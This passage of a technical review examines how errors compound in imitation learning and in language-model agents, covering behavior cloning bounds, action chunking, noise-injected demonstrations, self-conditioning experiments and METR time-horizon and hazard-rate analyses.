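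The guarantee is also weaker for an expert that acts partly at random. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If every step can add a penalty, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as H², but it grows only linearly in H if no single action changes the expert's expected result by more than a fixed amount.

Even where a longer horizon doesn't increase the error, the ability to correct a mistake can make learning easier. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but any mistake is easy to fix at the second step. A learner that has only recordings of the expert must learn the complicated pattern, while one that can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches can get the first action wrong and still match the expert's reward.

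### Tests with longer and longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training imitators on a simulated two-legged walker (Walker2d) and the Atari game Beamrider, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. Each imitator started with random parameters but had the same network design as its expert, so the realizability assumption held. They rescaled the scores so that a longer attempt wasn't worth more.

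The walker's shortfall hardly changed with the horizon. In Beamrider, the shortfall fell slightly, perhaps because a longer demonstration contains more examples. In a third task, a car had to avoid obstacles on a grid and could not recover from a collision. Its shortfall rose a little with the horizon.

The fourth task was a simple form of text generation. A small transformer learned from another transformer to complete strings of brackets, closing every open bracket in the right order, and scored 1 only if the whole string was valid. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the shortfall clearly rose as the strings got longer. The researchers argue that the task itself gets harder with length because longer strings require a more complex policy. As evidence, they show that a rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert network's parameters, rises much more with the horizon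 in this task than in the car task.

That explanation fits the theory, but it narrows what horizon-independence means. The walker and Beamrider were chosen because a longer attempt just continues the same kind of task. In the one text task, length and difficulty rose together. The experiments also don't isolate the benefit of the logarithmic loss, since squared error gave similar results for the walker and the car.

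### An expert that makes mistakes

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that a severe penalty for long tasks returns when the demonstrations contain errors. The paper assumes that the expert follows a good policy most of the time, but that at each step, with probability η, some other source chooses the action. The learner's goal is to perform as well as the good policy would without these interruptions.

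With recordings alone, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to:

$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$$

At a noise level of 1 percent, this factor is 2.8 for a 100-step task and about 24,000 for a 1,000-step task. The chance that a demonstration has no corrupted step is nearly the inverse, 37 percent at 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 at 1,000. The factor applies even when the learner is given the frequency and form of the corruption. Cloning can still reproduce the noisy expert, including its mistakes, but it can't efficiently recover the good policy that the noise corrupted.

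A learner that acts for itself and asks the noisy expert about each state it reaches needs far fewer attempts. That number grows at most as the square of the horizon, and under some further conditions it doesn't depend on the horizon.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this by training language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and to solve school mathematics problems. In the addition task, they corrupted the teacher's output 20 percent of the time. For the mathematics problems, they made the teacher noisy by raising its sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, from 1 to 4. Their version of on-policy distillation clearly beat behavior cloning with the noisy teachers and roughly matched it with the clean ones. Both kinds of noise are heavy, so the experiments support the direction of the theory more than its exact rates. They also suggest one reason why learning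 from a teacher's feedback on the student's own attempts often works better than copying, even when student and teacher have the same architecture.

### Continuous actions

A language model picks each token from a fixed list, so it can match its expert exactly. A robot's action is usually a set of real numbers, such as forces or joint angles. If the expert turns a wheel by 2.137 degrees, the learner may turn it by 2.141, and it will almost never match the expert exactly. The probability p of at least one disagreement is then 1, and the argument that removed the dependence on the horizon gives no useful limit.

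Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple case in which a learner's average error shrinks as 1/n but it never matches the expert exactly. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) tries to address this by rounding continuous actions to a finite set, which makes exact matches possible again. But rounding introduces small errors, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that these can also compound.

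How fast errors grow depends on how the system responds to small errors. A system is *stable* if the effect of a disturbance fades. In the strong form of stability that Simchowitz and colleagues use, the effect shrinks exponentially, for example by 10 percent at every step. A system can be stable in *open loop*, when nothing reacts to its state, or in *closed loop*, when a policy observes the state and responds. Stability under the expert's control is the continuous counterpart of recoverability.

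Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning can be unsafe even when the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. They construct tasks in which the learner's error when it controls the system for H steps is at least about 1.05^H times the best achievable error on the expert's states, until it reaches a fixed ceiling. The factor is 131 for 100 steps and more than 17,000 for 200. The result holds for every learning method that uses only the expert's data and produces a "simple" policy. A simple policy acts on the current state alone, responds smoothly to it, and is either deterministic or equally random in every state.

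### Two systems that produce the same demonstrations

The core of the proof is a pair of systems, here called A and B. Each has a state of two numbers, x and y, and two actions, a and b. With one choice of the proof's parameter, they follow these rules:

$$\text{A:}\quad x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+0.3\,y_t+a_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=-0.3\,x_t+0.6\,y_t+b_t$$

$$\text{B:}\quad x_{t+1}=-0.95\,x_t+0.3\,y_t+a_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=0.6\,y_t+b_t$$

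With no action, both systems settle back to zero. In A, x would grow by 20 percent per step on its own, but a positive x pushes y down, and the lower y then pulls x back.

The demonstrations start with x at zero and y nonzero. In both systems the expert sets a to −0.3y, which cancels the influence of y and keeps x at zero, so the demonstrations from A and B look the same. The two experts differ only when x is not zero, which never happens in the demonstrations. In A the expert would respond with −1.2x, and in B with +0.95x. Either response brings x back to zero in a single step.

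The learner copies the visible habit, −0.3y, and must choose its own response, kx. The deviation then multiplies by 1.2 + k at each step in A, and by −0.95 + k in B. It shrinks in A only if k is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in B only if k is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of k works for both. With the best compromise, k = −0.125, the deviation grows by 7.5 percent per step in either system, or more than a thousandfold over 100 steps. Copying the visible habit also removes the link with y that kept A stable.

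The full construction adds a region where the expert follows a curved function that a learner cannot learn exactly from any finite number of demonstrations. A learner that starts there makes a small error in its first action, and this error becomes the initial deviation in x.

In simulations on such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that the learner did worse on its own attempts as training went on, even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Sending zero or random actions led to larger errors at first, but these didn't accumulate, and both did better in the end than every learned policy. The system was designed to be difficult, and the goal was to keep one number near zero in a system that returns to zero by itself, whereas in most tasks a robot that does nothing fails.

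Errors grow faster when the system is unstable without control, like a pole balanced on end. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in some such tasks the error grows as 2^H up to a ceiling, and that no learning method or type of policy can prevent this using only clean expert demonstrations. But plain cloning avoids this growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. A developer who knew the exact dynamics could also avoid exponential growth by rejecting every policy that makes the system unstable.

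### Action chunking, diffusion policies and noise

Robot imitation works much better in practice than these worst cases suggest, partly because engineers rarely use such simple policies. Under *action chunking*, a policy observes the state, predicts the next several actions, and carries them all out before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially in a system that is stable in open loop.

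A robot can do better by looking less often in systems A and B, because the damage there comes from the learner's wrong reaction to x, which multiplies the deviation at every step. During a chunk the learner doesn't react, so the system's own stability can shrink the deviation. If deviations fade by 10 percent per step, less than a fifth of one remains after 16 steps. With long enough chunks, the error in the learner's own attempts is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, whatever the horizon. The proof assumes that the learned policy would be stable in some possibly wrong model of the system.

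The robot gets this benefit only if it executes the whole chunk. Predicting many actions but executing only the first leaves the feedback problem in place. Zhang and colleagues found that, with 100 demonstrations of a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate. Chunking badly hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without constant control. Chunking often suits robot arms because the policy only chooses target positions, and a fast low-level controller keeps the arm close to them.

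*Diffusion policies* produce an action by starting from random noise and refining it in stages. Because their randomness can differ from state to state, they aren't "simple" policies, so the lower bound of 1.05^H for systems that are stable on their own doesn't apply to them. Suppose a policy in system A picks at random between the two experts' responses to x at each step. Half the time it picks −1.2x and the deviation vanishes. Otherwise the deviation slightly more than doubles. After five steps, there is about a 3 percent chance that any deviation remains, but if it does, it is 46 times its original size. Simchowitz and colleagues call this pattern a benign gambler's ruin because large errors still occur, but only rarely. In their simulations, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning, and combining it with chunks of four or eight actions did better still.

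For systems that are unstable without control, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the robot executes them during demonstrations, but record the actions the expert intended. In systems A and B, the noise would push x away from zero, and the recordings would then show whether the expert responds with −1.2x or +0.95x. Small disturbances are enough, because the learner needs examples only of how the expert recovers near its normal path. The noise pushes the system furthest in the directions in which errors grow fastest, so the recordings cover those directions best.

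When half of the demonstrations contain noise, the learner's error grows at most linearly with the horizon, provided that the system and the policies respond smoothly. The other half are kept clean because noise also shifts the average path, and a learner trained only on noisy runs can have a permanent error. On HalfCheetah, collecting data once in this way worked about as well as methods that repeatedly return to the expert. Recording the noisy action instead of the intended one ruined the result.

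Later experiments suggest that stability is only part of the reason chunking works. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunking with a *delayed* policy on 90 simulated manipulation tasks from the Libero benchmark, using 50 human demonstrations of each task. A delayed policy chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. It matched or exceeded the success rate of chunking.

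Lazzati and colleagues agree that chunking reduces compounding error, but find that a policy that acts on older observations often gets the same benefit. One reason is that people react late, so the human demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps before. On some other tasks this delayed policy did worse than chunking, which they attribute to *implicit ensembling*. A chunked policy learns to predict the same action from observations of several different ages, and switching between these predictions has an effect like averaging several models. When they ran a chunked policy one action at a time with random delays, it matched ordinary chunking in all their simulated and real-robot tests. Zhang and colleagues' theory gives conditions under which chunking is sufficient to stop exponential growth, but these results suggest that it doesn't account for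 all of the improvement that engineers see.

The table collects the main growth rates. The quadratic and exponential entries describe worst cases, which a particular task may not resemble.

| Setting | Assumptions | Growth with the horizon H |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete actions, separate rule for each step (Rajaraman and colleagues) | Cost at every step; expert queries don't help in the worst case | Cost grows as H² |
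| Discrete actions, separate rule for each step (Foster and colleagues) | Cost at every step, expert queries, fixed μ | Cost grows linearly |
| Discrete actions, one shared rule (Foster and colleagues) | Deterministic expert among the candidate policies | None for a pass-or-fail score, linear for a cost at every step |
| Discrete actions, noisy expert (Sriraman and colleagues) | Learner must match the noise-free policy | Demonstrations needed grow exponentially; with expert queries, at most as H² |
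| Continuous actions, system stable on its own (Simchowitz and colleagues) | Clean demonstrations, simple policy | Error grows exponentially, up to a ceiling |
| Continuous actions, system stable on its own (Zhang and colleagues) | Clean demonstrations, long enough action chunks | None |
| Continuous actions, system unstable on its own (Simchowitz and colleagues) | Clean demonstrations, any policy | Error grows exponentially, up to a ceiling |
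| Continuous actions, system unstable on its own (Zhang and colleagues) | Noise in half of the demonstrations, smooth system and policies | Error grows at most linearly |

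## Whether language-model agents drift over long tasks

The best-known argument that errors compound in language models comes from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. In slides for a New York University debate in March 2023, he argued that models that write one token at a time are "doomed" to go wrong in long answers. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that the model can never get back. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability:

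$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

At e = 0.01, this is 37 percent for 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens.

The same calculation gave the learner driver's chance of completing a lap without a slip, and it involves no covariate shift. Drift would be a further problem, in which an agent's mistakes lead to unfamiliar histories where its error rate is higher. LeCun's formula cannot capture this effect because it counts any single error as failure, and drift matters only if an agent can still succeed after some errors.

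### Harmless, clustered and repaired errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to the steps of a task. Like LeCun, they assume that every step has the same, independent chance of being right and that the model never corrects itself. They state both assumptions explicitly and make them only to build intuition. Their experiments show that the first assumption is false.

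The formula also depends on what counts as an error. A model that writes "large" where an expert would write "big" does no harm, and an agent that opens the wrong file usually loses only a turn. So e should count only the errors that rule out a correct result, which may be far rarer than departures from what an expert would do. The 32-billion-parameter agent that Song and colleagues trained solved 61.4 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. If it wrote 20,000 tokens per attempt and every failure came from one such error, e would be about 1 in 40,000. Some value of e fits any success rate at a single length, so the formula can't be used to predict success on long tasks until someone measures e separately.

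The assumption that errors are independent also fails, because errors cluster. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs at 2 percent of steps on the other half. Its average error rate is 1 percent, but it completes 57 percent of 100-step tasks, compared with 37 percent if every step had an independent 1 percent chance of error. It completes more because its errors are concentrated in attempts that would mostly have failed anyway.

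The assumption that matters most for long tasks is that the agent never corrects its errors. If an agent makes an error at 1 percent of steps but repairs 90 percent of its errors, only 0.1 percent of steps contain an error it doesn't repair. The table shows the effect of different repair rates.

| Share of errors repaired | Fatal errors per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
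|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 0.005 | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The time spent on repairs barely affects the success rate. If each repair takes ten extra steps, during which the agent can make new errors, a 100-step task grows to about 110 steps at a repair rate of 90 percent, and the success rate is still about 90 percent.

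Recovery slows the exponential decline in an agent's chance of success but doesn't remove it. If two agents each make an error on 1 percent of steps, one that repairs 90 percent of its errors has about the same chance of completing 1,000 steps, 37 percent, as one without recovery has of completing 100. LeCun is right that an agent with any constant rate of fatal errors eventually fails, but how many steps it completes first depends heavily on the repair rate.

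Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the same mathematics. If p is the accuracy per step, the length that a model completes with probability s is:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Raising the per-step success rate p from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point to the score on a single-step test, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same overall success rate. Agents can therefore improve slowly on short questions while improving quickly on long tasks.

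The table assumes that the repair rate stays the same throughout the task. The rate would fall if having several mistakes in its history made it harder for an agent to get back on course.

### Whether errors in the history cause more errors

Researchers studied a token-level form of this problem before language-model agents existed. A text generator trained only on correct histories must continue its own output when used, a mismatch called *exposure bias*. In 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed *scheduled sampling*, which replaces some of the correct earlier words with the model's own predictions, increasingly often as training goes on. The label remains the next word of the original sentence, even if it no longer fits after the model's own word. DAgger avoids this difficulty because an expert labels the state the learner actually reached. Sinha and colleagues recount that Ranzato and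 colleagues proposed reinforcement learning instead, also in 2015, so that a model would learn to correct mistakes in its earlier output.

To test whether current models have a similar problem, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. At every turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested seven open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without writing out their reasoning.

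All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Its average accuracy over those turns was therefore at most about 95.5 percent. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, the chance of a flawless run would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

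The decline could have come from the growing length of the history, or from mistakes in the history making further mistakes more likely, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. To separate the two, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the first turn even when the history contained no errors, so length alone lowered it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers set that share themselves, which shows that the errors caused the further decline and didn't merely occur in the harder runs.

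Larger models were more accurate over long tasks, but they were no less affected by earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but got worse as errors were added. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models are trained to produce a likely continuation of a text, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

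### Models trained to reason

The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models ran in "thinking" mode, where they reason before answering, as reinforcement learning had trained them to do. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of how many earlier answers in the history were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have weakened the models' tendency to continue a text in the most likely way and trained them to get the task right. Alternatively, the format may have helped, because these models reason at each turn without seeing their reasoning from earlier turns. In the samples the researchers read, the models never referred to their earlier answers.

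In other tests, the researchers removed older turns from the history of a model without thinking, which weakened self-conditioning and let the model keep going for longer. This works when the latest total contains everything the model needs, but an agent repairing software usually can't discard what it has learned about the code.

Prompting models to reason step by step, without the thinking mode, did not remove self-conditioning. Asking them to check their earlier totals helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up their context window sooner. The thinking models often failed to check correctly, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while recalculating. The experiments therefore show that some reasoning models avoid self-conditioning on this task, but not that training on outcomes was the reason.

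Reasoning also lets a model carry out more steps within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of additions each model could complete in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 failed beyond six when they answered directly. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If steps fail independently, GPT-5's result corresponds to one uncorrected error in roughly 10,000 steps. A long chain of tokens therefore need not fail at the lengths a 1 percent error rate would suggest.

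Keeping a running total is much simpler than most work people give to agents. To look for the same problem in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar to self-conditioning appeared in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33 percent on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48 percent on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld. Typically, the agent repeated the same unsuccessful search or kept relying on a wrong note about what it had already tried. These percentages depend on the researchers' judgment, and without a controlled comparison they can't establish that the first mistake caused the later ones.

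### Drift in software agents

Two groups have measured how far software agents diverge from the models they were trained to imitate. Lauffer and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two student models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained by behavior cloning on its transcripts. Each model attempted the same ten problems 50 times.

For every turn, the researchers converted the whole history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, using a model that gives similar texts similar numbers. They fitted one bell-shaped distribution to the student's lists and another to the expert's, then calculated the Fréchet distance between the two, which grows as their centers or spreads differ more.

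The students were trained on the expert's transcripts, but their histories still drifted away from the expert's. The distance between them dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. The distance between random groups of the expert's own attempts stayed very low, so ordinary variation between attempts doesn't explain the result.

A greater distance doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. A student that tests a repair in a different but equally good way also moves away from the expert. Each history contains all earlier turns, so a difference at turn 12 is still present at turn 40, even if the student has since acted exactly as the expert would have. The measurements show that the student's states become less like the training data, which is the condition for covariate shift, but they don't show how much worse the student acts in those states.

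Some separate evidence shows bad behavior late in these attempts. Lauffer and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the failures of a similar 32-billion-parameter student. It classified 58 percent of the failed attempts that ended without a submitted repair as stuck in a loop. The loops resemble self-conditioning, in which each repeated command in the history makes the next repetition more likely, but the researchers did not test this by altering the histories.

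Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared the actions of student and teacher in the same states. Their student had 4 billion parameters and their teacher 30 billion. The student attempted 100 software problems once each, and at every token the researchers compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the possible next tokens. They report the average *reverse KL divergence*:

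$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_\theta}}\left[\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_T(a\mid s)}\right]$$

Here π_θ is the student, π_T the teacher, a the next token and s the text before it. The value is 0 if the two models give identical probabilities. It rises when the student gives high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher. The states come from the student's own attempts, so the measure covers the situations that a test on held-out demonstrations misses.

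Before training, the divergence was about 0.27. Fine-tuning on the teacher's transcripts first reduced it to about 0.10, but further training raised it to about 0.126. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.10 means that the teacher gives the student's tokens, on a geometric average, about 90 percent of the probability the student does. At 0.126 the figure is 88 percent, so the rebound is small.

Li and colleagues attribute the rebound to covariate shift, but overfitting to the transcripts could also raise the divergence, for example by making the student too confident in its choices. Their explanation has some support, because the divergence stayed near 0.10 when they used a form of DAgger, whose training data includes states the student reached. But the divergence is an average over whole attempts by one small model, so we can't tell from it whether the gap widens between the first turn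 and the last.

### METR's time horizons

These experiments involve small students or an artificial task. The main evidence about the most capable agents on long tasks comes from METR, a research non-profit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes its current method. METR has software engineers attempt 228 tasks, typically about four times each, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. It uses an expert's value for the 29 percent of tasks that lack a usable measurement.

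AI agents attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to each agent's success rate against the time people need for the task. An agent's 50 percent *time horizon* is the human time at which its curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes. The horizon is based on how long the task takes a person, not how long it takes the agent, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run unattended for four hours.

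The last model on METR's chart is Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives it a horizon of at least 16 hours and cautions that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The rise from minutes to hours rules out a version of LeCun's argument in which e is fixed for all language models, but it doesn't show whether agents reached longer tasks by making fewer errors or by repairing more of them.

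### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results fit a very simple rule. Each agent has a constant chance of failing in every minute that the task would take a person. If T₅₀ is the 50 percent time horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

The time horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord explains that this pattern would arise if a task consisted of many subtasks and the agent had to complete all of them to succeed. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

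The rule also fixes how much shorter a task must be for the agent to be more reliable:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.32$$

The task length an agent can complete with 90 percent reliability is about a seventh of its 50 percent horizon, and the length for 99 percent is about a seventieth. The best agent in Ord's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise.

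A constant failure rate fits a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, much less well. On its original suite, METR estimated the model's 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the 80 percent horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

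$$S(t)=e^{-(t/c)^k}$$

The constant c sets the time scale. The failure rate stays constant during a task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, while the human estimate was about 0.37. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute as it gets further into a task, which would be the opposite of drift.

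At k = 0.6, the 80 percent horizon should be about 0.15 of the 50 percent horizon, which is closer to the Opus 4.5 figures but still too high. Ord had expected a much lower k for that model and was puzzled that the estimate was similar to those for other agents. He cautions that the data for any single model are noisy.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

A falling failure rate in the pooled data need not mean that the rate falls within any task, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to his 2025 paper. METR compares short tasks with different, longer ones rather than observing one long task minute by minute, and some tasks are much easier for an AI than others that take a person the same time.

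A hypothetical set of tasks shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, but its half-life is 24 minutes on a third of the tasks, 5.3 hours on another third and 100 hours on the rest, with the same mixture at every task length. Its overall success rate is then 80 percent on tasks of 27 minutes and 50 percent on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, matching the figures for Opus 4.5.

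At 27 minutes, about nine in ten failures come from the hardest third of tasks. At nearly five hours, the agent almost never completes a task from that third but still completes 97 percent of the easiest. Because the hard tasks lower the success rate early and the easy ones keep it up later, a single curve fitted to all the tasks has a declining failure rate, even though the failure rate does not decline for any individual task.

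Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this result. If the 80 percent horizon on METR's standard curve is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, exactly the same curve can come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or from a mixture in which the failure rate rises within every task. We therefore can't infer from the ratio of 0.09 whether Opus 4.5 became more or less reliable as it worked.

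Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. An agent's failure rate per human minute can appear to fall over that range because the longer tasks aren't much harder. Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon is in this range, so a small change in the measured success rate can move the horizon by many minutes.

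### Evidence from repeated attempts

Repeated attempts at the same tasks can test whether an agent's failure rate is constant in a way that a single success curve can't. If the failure rate on a task is constant, the agent's chance of succeeding twice in a row at a task of length t equals its chance of succeeding once at a task of length 2t. This still holds when averaged over easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. Requiring two successes should therefore halve the time horizon, and requiring four should quarter it.

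The measured reduction is smaller. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four successes shortened the horizon by a factor of about 2.4 on average. METR's data also contain many tasks that an agent either always or never completes. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of the sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time, compared with about 60 percent predicted for independent attempts.

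This agreement suggests that tasks differ more than a mixture of constant failure rates would require. If so, the success rate on each task must fall more steeply with length to produce the same overall curve. In Zhao's model, this means the failure rate rises within a task, as it would if errors compounded.

Zhao estimated the trend in failure rate for the models in METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a decline for any of them. On the original suite, the 95 percent intervals indicated a rising rate for all five of the most capable models tested. On the newer suite, they indicated a rising rate for only three of the five leading models that allowed the same comparison, and for none of the ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

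These estimates come from a preprint by a single author and depend on assumptions that METR's data can't test. If attempts at the same task share a cause of failure, such as a faulty server, their outcomes match more often and the failure rate falsely appears to rise. The estimates also depend on the assumption that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer task. If longer tasks pose harder problems from the start, success can fall steeply with length even though the agent doesn't become less reliable as it works.

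Zhao proposes giving agents successively longer portions of the same task, repeating each portion and deliberately inserting errors. This test would apply the controlled method of Sinha and colleagues to realistic work and could directly measure how often an agent recovers.

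## Recovery taught by an expert

The word "recovery" can describe a task, a set of recordings or a policy. A task permits recovery if an expert could still complete it after a mistake, which is what a small μ means. Recordings contain recovery if some of them show the situations that follow a mistake and the actions that lead back on course. A policy has learned recovery if it gets back on course when it acts alone.

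A task can permit recovery even when the demonstrations contain no examples of it, as with the learner driver's circuit and the recorded laps. When there are examples, the policy may still not learn to recover, because they are too rare to influence training much or because it relies on a misleading cue, like the brake lamp. Occasionally a policy gets back on course without any examples, for instance because the system settles back by itself.

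Behavior cloning can learn to steer back from the grass just as it learns to take a bend, if the recorded driving includes examples of it. The claim that imitators can't recover from mistakes is therefore true, at most, of imitators whose training data lack recoveries. Engineers can add recoveries by putting deviations into the demonstrations before training, or by letting a partly trained policy act and having the expert correct its mistakes.

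### Shifted cameras

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA (2016) applied Pomerleau's remedy for ALVINN, camera images shifted to one side, to a much larger network 25 years later. They put three cameras behind the windshield of a car that a person drove normally. The left and right cameras recorded roughly what the center camera would have if the car had been closer to one side of its lane. Software produced further shifts and rotations by distorting the image from the nearest camera. For each altered image, the researchers replaced the driver's steering with a command that would bring the car back to its proper position and direction within two seconds.

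*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account of the project, describes its first experiment, which used three GoPro cameras attached to a car's hood with suction cups. The network only had to identify from a single image which camera had taken it, and so whether the viewpoint was off center. In the 2016 system, the researchers varied the size of the artificial shifts randomly, with twice the spread they had measured in human driving, so the training images included larger deviations than people normally produce.

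The trained network steered for about 98 percent of a typical drive between two towns in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. At six seconds per human intervention, the figure the team assumed in its simulations, that is one intervention every five minutes. The car also drove ten miles on a divided highway without an intervention. Bojarski and colleagues wrote that a car trained only on the human's driving would slowly drift off the road, but like Pomerleau, they reported no comparison showing how much the extra images contributed.

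*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes shifted images and additional cameras as common remedies for drift. Like Pomerleau's version, these methods depend on simple geometry. NVIDIA's software treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This distorted cars, poles and trees, but Bojarski and colleagues found that it did little harm to training. A bigger limitation is that the label is always to return to the center. If the shifted car would be in the path of a truck, the best response may be to brake, and no camera has recorded how the truck's driver would react.

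### Noise while the expert acts

Examples can also come from adding noise while the expert acts, the method that Zhang and colleagues analyzed in 2026. Laskey, Lee and colleagues had already used it in *DART* (2017) with people operating a robot. The noise makes the robot stray a little and the person has to bring it back, so the recordings contain real corrections and nobody has to calculate the labels.

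The noise should resemble the errors that the trained robot will make. DART, short for Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories, estimates those errors from a first policy, trained on a few demonstrations. It compares this policy's commands with the expert's in the demonstrated states:

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{H}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\hat\pi(s_h)-\pi^E(s_h)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_h)-\pi^E(s_h)\big)^{\top}\right]$$

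Here π̂(s) and π^E(s) are the policy's and the expert's commands, each a list of numbers. The result is a covariance matrix, which describes how large the policy's errors are in each direction and which errors tend to occur together. If the robot errs mostly sideways, the software pushes the expert mostly sideways in the next demonstrations. The researchers also scale up the noise, because they expect the finished policy to make larger errors on its own than on the expert's states.

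Laskey and colleagues tested this with four people who taught a Toyota robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more under each condition, so every policy learned from 40. The policies trained without noise succeeded in 49 percent of the tests. Those trained with noise that had three times the variance of the first policy's errors succeeded in 79 percent, and those trained with six times the variance succeeded in 72 percent. The researchers suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the demonstrators. With only four demonstrators and one task, the difference between 79 and 72 percent could also be chance.

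DART performed as well as DAgger in four simulated walking and running tasks with a trained network as the expert. Noise of equal strength in every direction performed worse than DAgger, so DART's estimate of the robot's errors was important. According to the DART paper, noise brings no benefit if the robot can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

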